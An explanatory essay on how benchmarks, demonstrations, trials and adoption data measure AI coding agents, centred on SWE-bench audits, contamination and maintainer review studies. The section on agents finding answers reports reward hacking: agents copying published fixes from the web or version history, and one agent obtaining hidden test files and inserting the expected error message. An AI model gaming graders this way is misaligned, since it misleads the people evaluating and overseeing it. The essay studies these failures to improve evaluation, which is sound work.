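# Benchmarks, Demonstrations, Field Trials and Adoption Data as Evidence of What AI Agents Can Do

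## What is being claimed when someone says agents can or cannot do real work?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, using tools to do things such as run code or edit files. Companies now run agents that write software, answer customers, do research on the web and operate ordinary office programs by clicking and typing. People disagree about whether agents can do real work, meaning the work people do for a living. They mostly cite four kinds of evidence: scores on standard tests, product-launch demonstrations, randomized trials, and records of use inside companies. Most of the cases come from software engineering, because all four kinds of evidence exist there.

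The evidence often seems to conflict. In October 2026, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), a French trade-press article on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reported that Claude writes 90% of its own code. In the same month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for a new model, reported no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. These findings concern different companies, but they would be compatible even if they concerned the same one. A model can write most of a company's code without speeding up its research much if writing code was never what held the research up.

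### One task, from request to merge

Suppose a user of an open-source calendar program reports that all-day events created in Auckland show up a day early in London. One of the volunteers who maintain the program passes the report to a coding agent and asks for a fix.

On its own, a language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and a loop in which to act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions, a list of available tools and a description of the working folder, and sends it all to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command that lists the files. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the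 end of the text and sends the longer text back. This repeats until the model returns a final message. One request can take hundreds of tool calls, so the harness also has to keep the text within the maximum length the model can process. Codex does this by replacing a long history with a shorter version.

In the calendar case, the model might search for the code that handles dates, read it, write a small test that reproduces the error, and edit the line that converts all-day events to local time. It might then run the project's tests, find that the edit has broken something else, fix that, and run them again. Finally, it might report that the bug is gone, but the report alone doesn't show that the fix worked. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the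 outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

To get the fix into the program, the volunteer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a code base that someone reviews and then merges or rejects. GitHub, which hosts the project, describes the usual stages in *About pull requests*. The edits sit on a branch, a separate version of the code where they can't break anyone else's work. Once the pull request is open, other people can see the edits, automated checks run, and reviewers comment line by line. Here the maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter the project, notices that the new code duplicates an existing function and that the documentation still describes the old behaviour. The agent revises both, and the maintainer merges the change.

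Anthropic uses "harness" and "scaffold" interchangeably, whereas Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" for the instructions, tools and format that the model works from, and "harness" for what makes the agent run. More importantly, Anthropic notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating a model and a harness together. So "agents cannot do this" may be true of a model in a bare harness but false of the same model with better tools.

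### Four claims in one sentence

Take the sentence "AI agents cannot do a software engineer's work." It could be denying any of these:

- a *possibility claim*, that an agent can do a task at least once under some conditions;
- a *reliability claim*, that an agent does a class of tasks at a stated success rate;
- a *productivity claim*, that people or teams achieve more with agents than they would without them;
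- a *deployment claim*, that organisations in fact have agents doing a kind of work and keep the results.

A single genuine success shows that it is possible for an agent to do a task. Denying that possibility is a strong claim, because the denial must hold for every model, every harness and any number of attempts. A claim that agents are reliable has no definite meaning until it specifies the class of tasks and the success rate.

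Two measures that Anthropic explains show how far possibility and reliability can drift apart. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts and the attempts are independent, then over three attempts

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%, and pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

An unreliable agent can be nearly perfect for someone who can run it several times and recognise a good answer, yet fail more often than not for someone who needs three customers in a row served correctly. An average score of 50% might come from an agent that succeeds half the time on every task, or from one that always succeeds on half the tasks and never on the rest. Extra attempts don't help with the second agent, but a manager who knows which tasks it can do can rely on it completely for those tasks.

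Productivity claims compare what happened with what would have happened without AI. The difference is usually called uplift, meaning how much faster or more valuable a person's work becomes. Deployment claims are about what organisations do, which depends on price, law, trust and habit as well as on the agents' ability.

Some of the four claims can be true while others are false. A hypothetical firm has 100 bug reports that would each take an engineer two hours to fix, or 200 hours in all. An agent attempts all of them and fixes 60. The possibility claim is true, because one fix is enough to establish it, but a claim of 90% reliability is false. Checking each attempt takes half an hour, or 50 hours in all, and engineers then spend 80 hours fixing the remaining 40 bugs by hand. The total is 130 hours instead of 200, so the productivity claim is true. But the firm's contracts forbid sending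 client code to an outside model, and it drops the agent after the pilot, so the deployment claim is false.

If checking instead takes an hour and a half per attempt, the total rises to 230 hours and the agent makes the team slower, even though what it can do hasn't changed. Another firm in that position might keep the agent anyway, perhaps because its engineers find checking less tiresome than writing. The deployment claim would then be true even though the productivity claim is false.

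"A software engineer's work" can also mean either a task or the whole job. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe the job as a sandwich of deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it. They hold that AI compresses the middle layer, but that the other two resist automation in ways that better models alone will not overcome. They also say that AI capabilities are furthest along in software and that adoption there has been exceptionally fast, so they are not denying that agents can code. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, sounds more sweeping but grants that creating code has become much cheaper. His objection is that people cannot hand over their understanding of the code, which they need in order to own what they run. A list of bugs that agents had fixed would not rebut either essay, since neither claims that agents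 can't code. A better reply would be that agents can also learn to decide and deliver, which is a possibility or reliability claim about a different set of tasks.

### Where the evidence comes from

*Benchmarks.* A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, used to compare systems. Universities, AI companies and independent testing groups build them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In GSM8K, an older mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches exactly. Coding benchmarks usually rely on an automated grader, a program (typically a set of software tests) that marks answers right or wrong without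 human judgment. Testers observe how many answers pass, and infer that the agent has the broader ability and would do about as well on tasks outside the set.

*Launch demonstrations* come from the company releasing the product. In May 2026, the AI newsletter Latent Space relayed one from Google in which 93 parallel agents built a functioning operating system in 12 hours. The audience sees a finished product or a recording of one run, and has to infer what the agent would do with a task picked by someone outside the company. It learns how many earlier runs failed, or how much people helped, only if the company says so.

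Academic economists, companies and research groups run randomized trials. They assign people or tasks by chance to work with or without AI, so that other differences average out, and then compare the time taken or the work produced. This makes it unusually safe to infer that AI caused the difference. Random assignment does not show that the difference would be similar for other workers or for next year's tools. What a trial measures also depends on who is doing the work. The 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, timed developers who could use AI tools, not an agent working alone.

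*Adoption records* show how many employees use an agent, how much of the new code it wrote, or how many of its pull requests people merged. Companies hold most of these records, though outsiders can study public code. Readers infer from them that the agent is good at the work and worth its cost. METR describes such data as very large, fairly cheap to collect and wide in the range of tasks it covers, but often hard to reason about. Anthropic makes a related point about monitoring live systems, which shows what users really do but doesn't provide correct answers to check the agent's work against. A merged pull request does at least show that one person judged the change good enough to keep, but not how carefully that person reviewed it.

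Surveys are a fifth, cheap kind of evidence. Researchers ask people about their own work and infer how much AI has changed it. The wording of the questions matters a lot. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, it asked separately about speed and value because the two can differ. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of days can correctly say the task went many times faster, even if the project hardly needed a dashboard. Respondents also have to imagine how their month would have gone without AI, which nobody has observed.

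### Does the measure fit, and does the result travel?

Two questions apply to all of this evidence. The first is construct validity, or whether a test measures what its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed to test for things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) places a model's capabilities in the same class and contrasts them with a person's height, which can be measured with a tape. Suppose a benchmark includes the calendar bug, and its grader checks only which date appears in London. The benchmark is a sound test of whether the agent repaired the fault, but a poor test of whether a maintainer would accept the change, because the duplicated function and the outdated documentation don't affect the score.

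Researchers can partly check construct validity from benchmark scores. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others (convergent validity), and scores on these benchmarks should correlate less with scores on benchmarks of unrelated abilities (discriminant validity). Such agreement is reassuring, but benchmarks that share a flaw can also agree.

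The other question is external validity, which is whether the result holds outside the study. A measure can be accurate where researchers used it and still be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. When METR (2025) tested an agent on tasks from two open-source projects, it warned that both were large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and very strict standards for documentation, formatting and tests. Plenty of software has no such standards, and METR thought agents might do better there on those points.

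People in these arguments often cite a 95% confidence interval, which is a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The imaginary firm's agent succeeded in 60 of 100 attempts, which gives an interval of roughly 50% to 70% for its success rate. With 600 successes in 1,000 attempts, the interval would narrow to about 57% to 63%.

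A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the cases someone observes differ systematically from the cases left out. A larger sample does not remove it. METR (2026) encountered this problem in a later trial, when more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained probably had less to gain from using AI.

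## What does a SWE-bench score measure, and how can it mislead?

The calendar bug was reported by a user and fixed in a merged pull request. Open-source projects contain many thousands of such repairs, and SWE-bench uses them as test problems. For each one, the benchmark restores the code to its state before the repair and gives an agent the original bug report. The score is the percentage of bugs for which the agent's fix passes the project's tests. After August 2024, announcements of new models routinely included scores on a revised version, SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI, which had led the revision, stopped using it in February 2026.

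### How a finished repair becomes a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept a pull request if maintainers had merged it, it resolved a reported issue, and it changed the project's test files, because a contributor who edits the tests has probably added one for the bug. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the human fix, and dropped the candidate if no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

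The agent receives the text of the issue and the whole code base as it stood just before the fix. It does not see the tests or the reference patch, the human-written fix that the task comes from. When the agent has finished editing, the automated grader runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Regression tests passed on the old code and check that the edit has not broken anything else. The median task has about 50 regression tests. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, so a nearly correct fix gets no credit.

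If the calendar bug were a SWE-bench task, a fail-to-pass test might create an all-day event in Auckland and check its date in London, and the regression tests might check that ordinary meetings still move with the time zone. The duplicated function and the outdated documentation would not lower the agent's score. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers do reject patches that pass the tests.

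Much of the difficulty is finding the right place to edit. The average code base in the set has 438,000 lines, and the average reference patch adds or removes 33. In the 2023 study, a retrieval program picked out files for the models, and the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

### From 1,699 tasks to 500

Some early failures reflected problems with the benchmark rather than the models. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that the program ignored a setting called `copy`, and the project's developers responded by declaring the setting obsolete. The hidden test checks for a warning with the exact wording they chose while discussing the pull request, a discussion the agent never sees. An agent could therefore make the setting work, as the user seemed to want, and still fail the test.

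OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid fix. A single 2 or 3 was enough to discard the task. Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks had descriptions that were too vague, 61.1% had unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% in all. It then chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the longer tasks as it could.

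GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original benchmark with the best harness then available, and 33.2% of the new one. The new set was easier on average, which explains part of the increase. But OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of the same estimated difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The finished set covers a narrow kind of work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that the screeners expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks, and more than four hours for only three tasks. Bug fixes make up 87% of the set. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain nonetheless thought that very high scores would mean that models can fix small to medium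 issues in Python projects on their own. This claim about reliability is useful because it names the class of tasks, but it depends on the tasks being sound. Brand and Denain estimated that only 5% to 10% were faulty.

### The audit of February 2026

In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details of one particular solution. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the task description.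 The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes, has tests that are too narrow. The task is to make a diagram-drawing tool use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails before the tests start. In sympy, a mathematics library, one pull request fixed three issues in a function that finds modular roots. The benchmark's description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so agents often made the requested fix and failed on the other two.

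The figure of 59.4% invites a misreading, which is that most of SWE-bench Verified is broken. OpenAI had picked out the tasks where trouble was likeliest. The sum for the whole benchmark is

0.594 × 138 ≈ 82 flawed tasks, and 82 ÷ 500 ≈ 16%.

The audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks, so 16% is closer to a minimum than to an estimate. Their tests are unlikely to reject every sensible fix, because o3 solved these tasks consistently, but some may accept bad fixes. The 16% figure is already well above the 10% upper limit that Brand and Denain had proposed after reading 40 of the tasks that the five best systems all failed.

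If no agent could pass any of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers judged flawed, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was just below that. In June 2026, a table in R&D World (2026), compiled from the companies' own documents, listed Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 95.5%. That is about 478 passes, so at least 60 were on those tasks. An agent can sometimes pass a flawed task, for example by guessing the name `get_annotation`, but good guesses seem unlikely to explain 60 passes.

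### Answers in the training data

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench is highly vulnerable to this because its issues, their fixes and the discussions around them have been on the public web for years. OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one task, from Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1, information that is in the project's release notes but not in the task.

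To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the set. GPT-5 could see the reference patch and the tests, and had up to 15 turns to try different approaches. After each turn, another model judged how much new detail about the task the answers revealed. For the worst cases, a further check made sure that GPT-5's questions had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce at least some of the material. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix from a fragment of one task description, Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task's description and patch from its identification number alone.

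This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but weak evidence of how much that raised their scores, because a model that can recite a fix might have solved the issue anyway. In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for an effect on scores by comparing results on issues from before 2023 with results on later ones. Most models did about equally well on both. GPT-4 did worse on the newer issues, but the researchers had tested it on only a quarter of the tasks.

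Contamination and bad tests also make each other worse. Whether an agent passes the pylint task depends on remembering what a programmer named a function in 2021, which would help little on a well-made task. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark was in a model's training data. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

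### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro to avoid these problems. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. The benchmark excludes trivial edits, and the average reference solution changes 107 lines in four files. People rewrote the task descriptions, added lists of requirements and, where necessary, stated the names that the tests expect, which would have fixed the pylint task.

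Deng and colleagues tried to limit contamination in SWE-Bench Pro by using copyleft code and keeping some tasks private. The 731 public tasks come from projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. They expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data. Another 276 tasks come from startups' private code, and Scale AI keeps 858 more unpublished. GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the startup tasks. Familiarity with the public code could explain the gap, but the startup tasks could also be harder, and the two scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. When OpenAI ran its contamination probe on SWE-Bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete reference patch.

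OpenAI withdrew its recommendation within the year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* notes that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. R&D World listed the higher figure for Mythos 5 in June 2026. The starting point is debatable, since Deng and colleagues report 43.6% for the best model in their own tests. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review confirmed 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their verdicts put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

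The two counts can be set against the top score:

0.803 × 731 ≈ 587 passes

731 − 200 = 531 sound tasks, so at least 587 − 531 = 56 passes fell on broken ones

731 − 249 = 482 sound tasks, so at least 587 − 482 = 105 passes fell on broken ones

These are minimums, because they assume that the model passed every sound task. The 56 or 105 fixes may still be good, since an agent can do a task properly and also satisfy an unreasonable test. But for at least a tenth to a fifth of the passes, it is unclear what the pass means.

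OpenAI was not a neutral party, since its own GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on this benchmark, more than 20 points behind Anthropic's best model. However, an outside audit of the whole set supports OpenAI's conclusion, though with lower numbers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the audit found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, some because the tests required the exact class names the original programmer had used.

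### Why the errors do not cancel

Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions all cause good work to be marked as failing. Tests that check too little raise scores by passing incomplete fixes. In the second audit, weak tests were the fault engineers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks (about 69), while the agent-led review found them in only 4.1%. Contamination also raises scores.

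The errors in each direction don't reliably cancel out, because their size depends on the model. Suppose agent A properly fixes 70 bugs out of 100. Strict tests reject 12 of its good fixes and lax tests accept 7 of its bad ones, so it scores 65. Agent B properly fixes only 60, but it has seen the projects in training and tends to pick the names the tests require. Strict tests reject only 2 of its good fixes and lax tests accept 10 of its bad ones, so it scores 68. Both scores are within ten points of the true figure, but B ranks above A despite properly fixing fewer bugs.

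### Agents that find the answer instead of working it out

A grader of this kind runs tests on the final code, so an agent gets the same result whether it worked out the fix, copied it, or wrote code that merely returns what the tests look for. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns its score in a way the test's designers did not intend.

SWE-bench accidentally left one such route open. A project's version history records every change made to it, and the copies given to agents still contained changes made after the bug report, including the fix. An agent that searched the history could read the answer. The problem came to light in 2025. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* cites a Meta report from that year on leaking answers, and notes that the SWE-bench team has since removed the later history from the copies it distributes and cleaned them up further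 in early 2026.

Older copies remained in use, and many agents still had access to the public web. Jain works at Cursor, which sells a coding tool and trains its own model, Composer. His team had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without telling it which had passed. In 57% of the runs the agent had found the published fix online, and in 9% it had found the fix in the version history. Among the successful runs, 63% had retrieved the answer. A few agents went further, including one that obtained the hidden test files and wrote in the exact error message the tests expected.

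The team then removed the history, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and OpenAI's models generally lost less than the newer Claude models did. Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks with open access, some 400 of them with a retrieved answer, and about 534 with access restricted. The net loss of roughly 100 passes is a quarter of the 400, so the agent could apparently have solved most of those bugs without looking up the answer. The "63% retrieved" figure therefore greatly overstates how much of the score depended on retrieval. The 14-point drop is a better measure, though still rough. Jain found that the amount of looking up depended on the instructions, and rose when the team told the model to keep working without stopping.

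Looking up a known fix would be good practice in a real job, but it spoils the test because most bugs that people need fixed have no published answer yet. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model, describes altering the official SWE-Bench Pro environment so that agents could not read answers in the history. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The problem extends beyond old bugs. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) reports attempts to exploit the environment or the grader in 13.8% of runs on much longer tasks.

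### One model, several scores

Cursor's score of 87.1% for Opus 4.8 is surprisingly far above the 69.2% listed in R&D World's table for the same model on the same benchmark. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the environment and the settings. In 2024 OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early retrieval system to 28.3% with a better harness. Brand and Denain got 33% from a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Verified, where DeepSeek had reported 57.6% with a different harness. Some harnesses make several attempts and submit the most promising, which costs more and doesn't show what a user would get from a single run.

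The right score to use depends on the claim. The score from the best harness anyone has built is the relevant one for judging whether an agent can do a task at all, while a comparison of two models needs the same harness for both. SWE-bench has a main leaderboard for complete systems of every kind and a separate track, Bash Only, for comparing the language models themselves. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names both the model and the harness in its coding results, which are 67 for GPT-6 Astra in Codex and 70 for Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code. The task set can also differ under the same benchmark name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the research group runs 484 of the 500 tasks because those are the ones it could validate on its own machines.

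Small differences between scores may also be due to chance. The usual standard error for a pass rate *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the margin is 3.5 points either side. When a benchmark is saturated, meaning the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the best systems, the differences between those scores are smaller than this margin. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos 5 scored 95.5% and Fable 5 scored 95.0%, a gap of two or three tasks. They are the same base model with different safeguards, as The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* explains.

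Newer benchmarks leave more room for scores to improve, but some have fewer tasks. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 74.1% for the new model and 72.7% for its predecessor on a benchmark called DeepSWE. DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to the software company Vellum, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 points and the lead amounts to fewer than two tasks. A task-by-task comparison could be more precise because both models faced the same tasks, but the announcement includes neither that nor error bars. It also reports each model's highest score across several effort settings, which tends to overstate performance because the scores are noisy. Some published tables do include error estimates, such as an Anthropic table for a science benchmark, reproduced by Vellum, which gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points.

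### What the laboratories report now, and why they still use benchmarks

By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both dropped SWE-bench from their main coding tables. The table below draws on OpenAI's September announcement and *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model it launched in November.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
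| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 55.8% | not listed | OpenAI |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 67.4% | not listed | OpenAI |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 50.9% | not listed | OpenAI |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 42.8% | 32.4% | 49.1% | Anthropic |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 65.5% | 56.3% | 69.9% | Anthropic |

GPT-6 Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 grew from 2 points to 10 between September and November, when FrontierCode changed versions. The instructions a model receives also affect its score. For version 1.1, OpenAI gave its model a standing message, much like the one it uses in Codex, that told it to write clean, mergeable code and reuse existing functions.

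Despite these problems, people still use benchmarks, partly because they cost less to run than studies with human developers. Once a benchmark exists, a program does the marking. OpenAI could run o3 on it 64 times to find the tasks worth auditing, which would be too expensive with human developers. Benchmarks are also repeatable. Cursor reran the same 731 tasks with the answers sealed off and saw what changed, whereas a developer repeating a task would already know the fix.

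Benchmark scores also allow rough comparison across companies and years. The best model resolved under 2% of SWE-bench in 2023. In 2026 Opus 4.8 resolved 73% of a benchmark designed to be harder, with the history removed and the web almost entirely blocked. The harness improved over those years along with the models, and some of the 73% will come from memory or lax tests. But even if every broken task in the larger count were a false pass, about 285 sound passes would remain, or 39% of the set, which is far too large an improvement to be due to chance.

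Outsiders found these faults because they could read the tasks. OpenAI now wants privately written tests, and Jain prefers benchmarks built on private code, such as Cursor's own. Secrecy prevents contamination by keeping answers out of training data, but it also stops anyone else from discovering that a test requires `get_annotation`. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". He wants publishers to report audit results, the tests' hidden requirements, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. For SWE-Bench Pro, that second score could cover the 482 tasks left after the engineers' review.

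OpenAI has done something similar for ExploitBench, a security benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included those flaws. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, on which the model scored 39%. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the whole 61-point gap cannot be attributed to training exposure, but a reader who saw only the 100% score would have a very different idea of what the model can do.

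## Do higher test scores mean more accepted work?

SWE-bench's tests miss faults like those the maintainer found in the calendar fix, so if a model scores 60%, maintainers might accept 60 of every 100 fixes, or far fewer. Even if a benchmark overstates what every model can do, it may still rank the models correctly, so a second question is whether people get more work accepted when they switch to a higher-scoring model.

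### Working code that nobody would merge

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours on average to resolve each issue. The agent passed the developers' hidden tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then read one randomly chosen run for each of 15 issues, looking for five kinds of fault, and judged that none of the 15 could be merged without changes.

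Four of those 15 runs had passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three lacked proper documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a functional fault that the hidden tests did not catch. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji. Its function behaved just like the human-written one, but it was longer, did not use an existing function that would have helped, and included needless checks. METR estimated that this run would take 15 minutes to fix and that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on an issue.

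The comparison was small, and the reviewers did not maintain either project. It also had no human baseline, and many human contributions might have failed the same inspection.

### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

METR addressed these weaknesses in its March 2026 study. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 pull requests that five AI models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The oldest model was from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was from late 2025. All but 31 of the pull requests had passed the automated grader.

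The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. They either accepted a pull request or asked for changes and gave the main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written the code, though they may sometimes have guessed. METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader, because they couldn't run the usual automated checks. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

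The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the human-written reference patches, which their projects had originally merged, and accepted 32 (68%). Most of the rejected ones probably came close to being accepted, since the maintainers rated the reference patches as 90% of the way to mergeable on average. A rejection in this study is therefore weaker evidence against a patch than it might seem.

METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Suppose an agent writes 100 fixes, of which 50 deserve to be merged, and reviewers accept 68% of deserving fixes and none of the others. They accept 34, and the correction recovers the true figure:

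0.34 ÷ 0.68 = 0.50

The correction assumes that reviewers are as strict with good AI patches as with good human ones, and that they never accept a bad patch. If they sometimes accept bad patches, dividing by 68% overstates the agents' performance. It could also understate it, if reviewers recognised some of the human fixes and accepted them for that reason. The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and the agent's 50% could be anything from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

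On average, the automated score was 24.2 percentage points above the corrected acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the correction the gap was 34.9 points. The average acceptance rate *m* follows from these two numbers:

*m* ÷ 0.68 − *m* = 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, so *m* ≈ 23%

Across the five models, about 58% of attempts passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the correction. In METR's summary, roughly half of the passing fixes were unfit to merge.

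The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest's larger gap comes from stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

### What the maintainers objected to

Some objections concerned code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. Other patches broke other code or did not solve the reported problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that functional errors made up a meaningful share of the rejections. The benchmark's tests missed those errors, so better tests would close part of the gap, though they would do little about style.

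The mix of faults changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing fixes functionally wrong. Maintainers accepted hardly more fixes from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7, although many issues that 3.7 had failed outright now had working fixes with poor code. Opus 4's higher test score therefore reflected real progress that a count of merges would have missed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

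METR also converted both measures into 50% time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it is estimated to succeed half the time.

| Model | Horizon according to the tests | Horizon according to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
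| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR trusts only the large overall difference between the two columns, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified vary too little in length to give precise individual values. The rankings are therefore tentative. The same model ranks first in both columns, but GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and level with the oldest model by the maintainers' decisions. A buyer who used test scores to choose between GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have chosen the model whose patches maintainers liked less.

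There is only weak evidence that the gap between test scores and acceptance is widening. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the standard error was 5.5, so the true difference could be zero. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, which removed GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks the gap matters less than it seems, according to The Decoder. He argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall closes quickly. That view can't be tested with the study's data, because its newest model was already more than a year old by November 2026.

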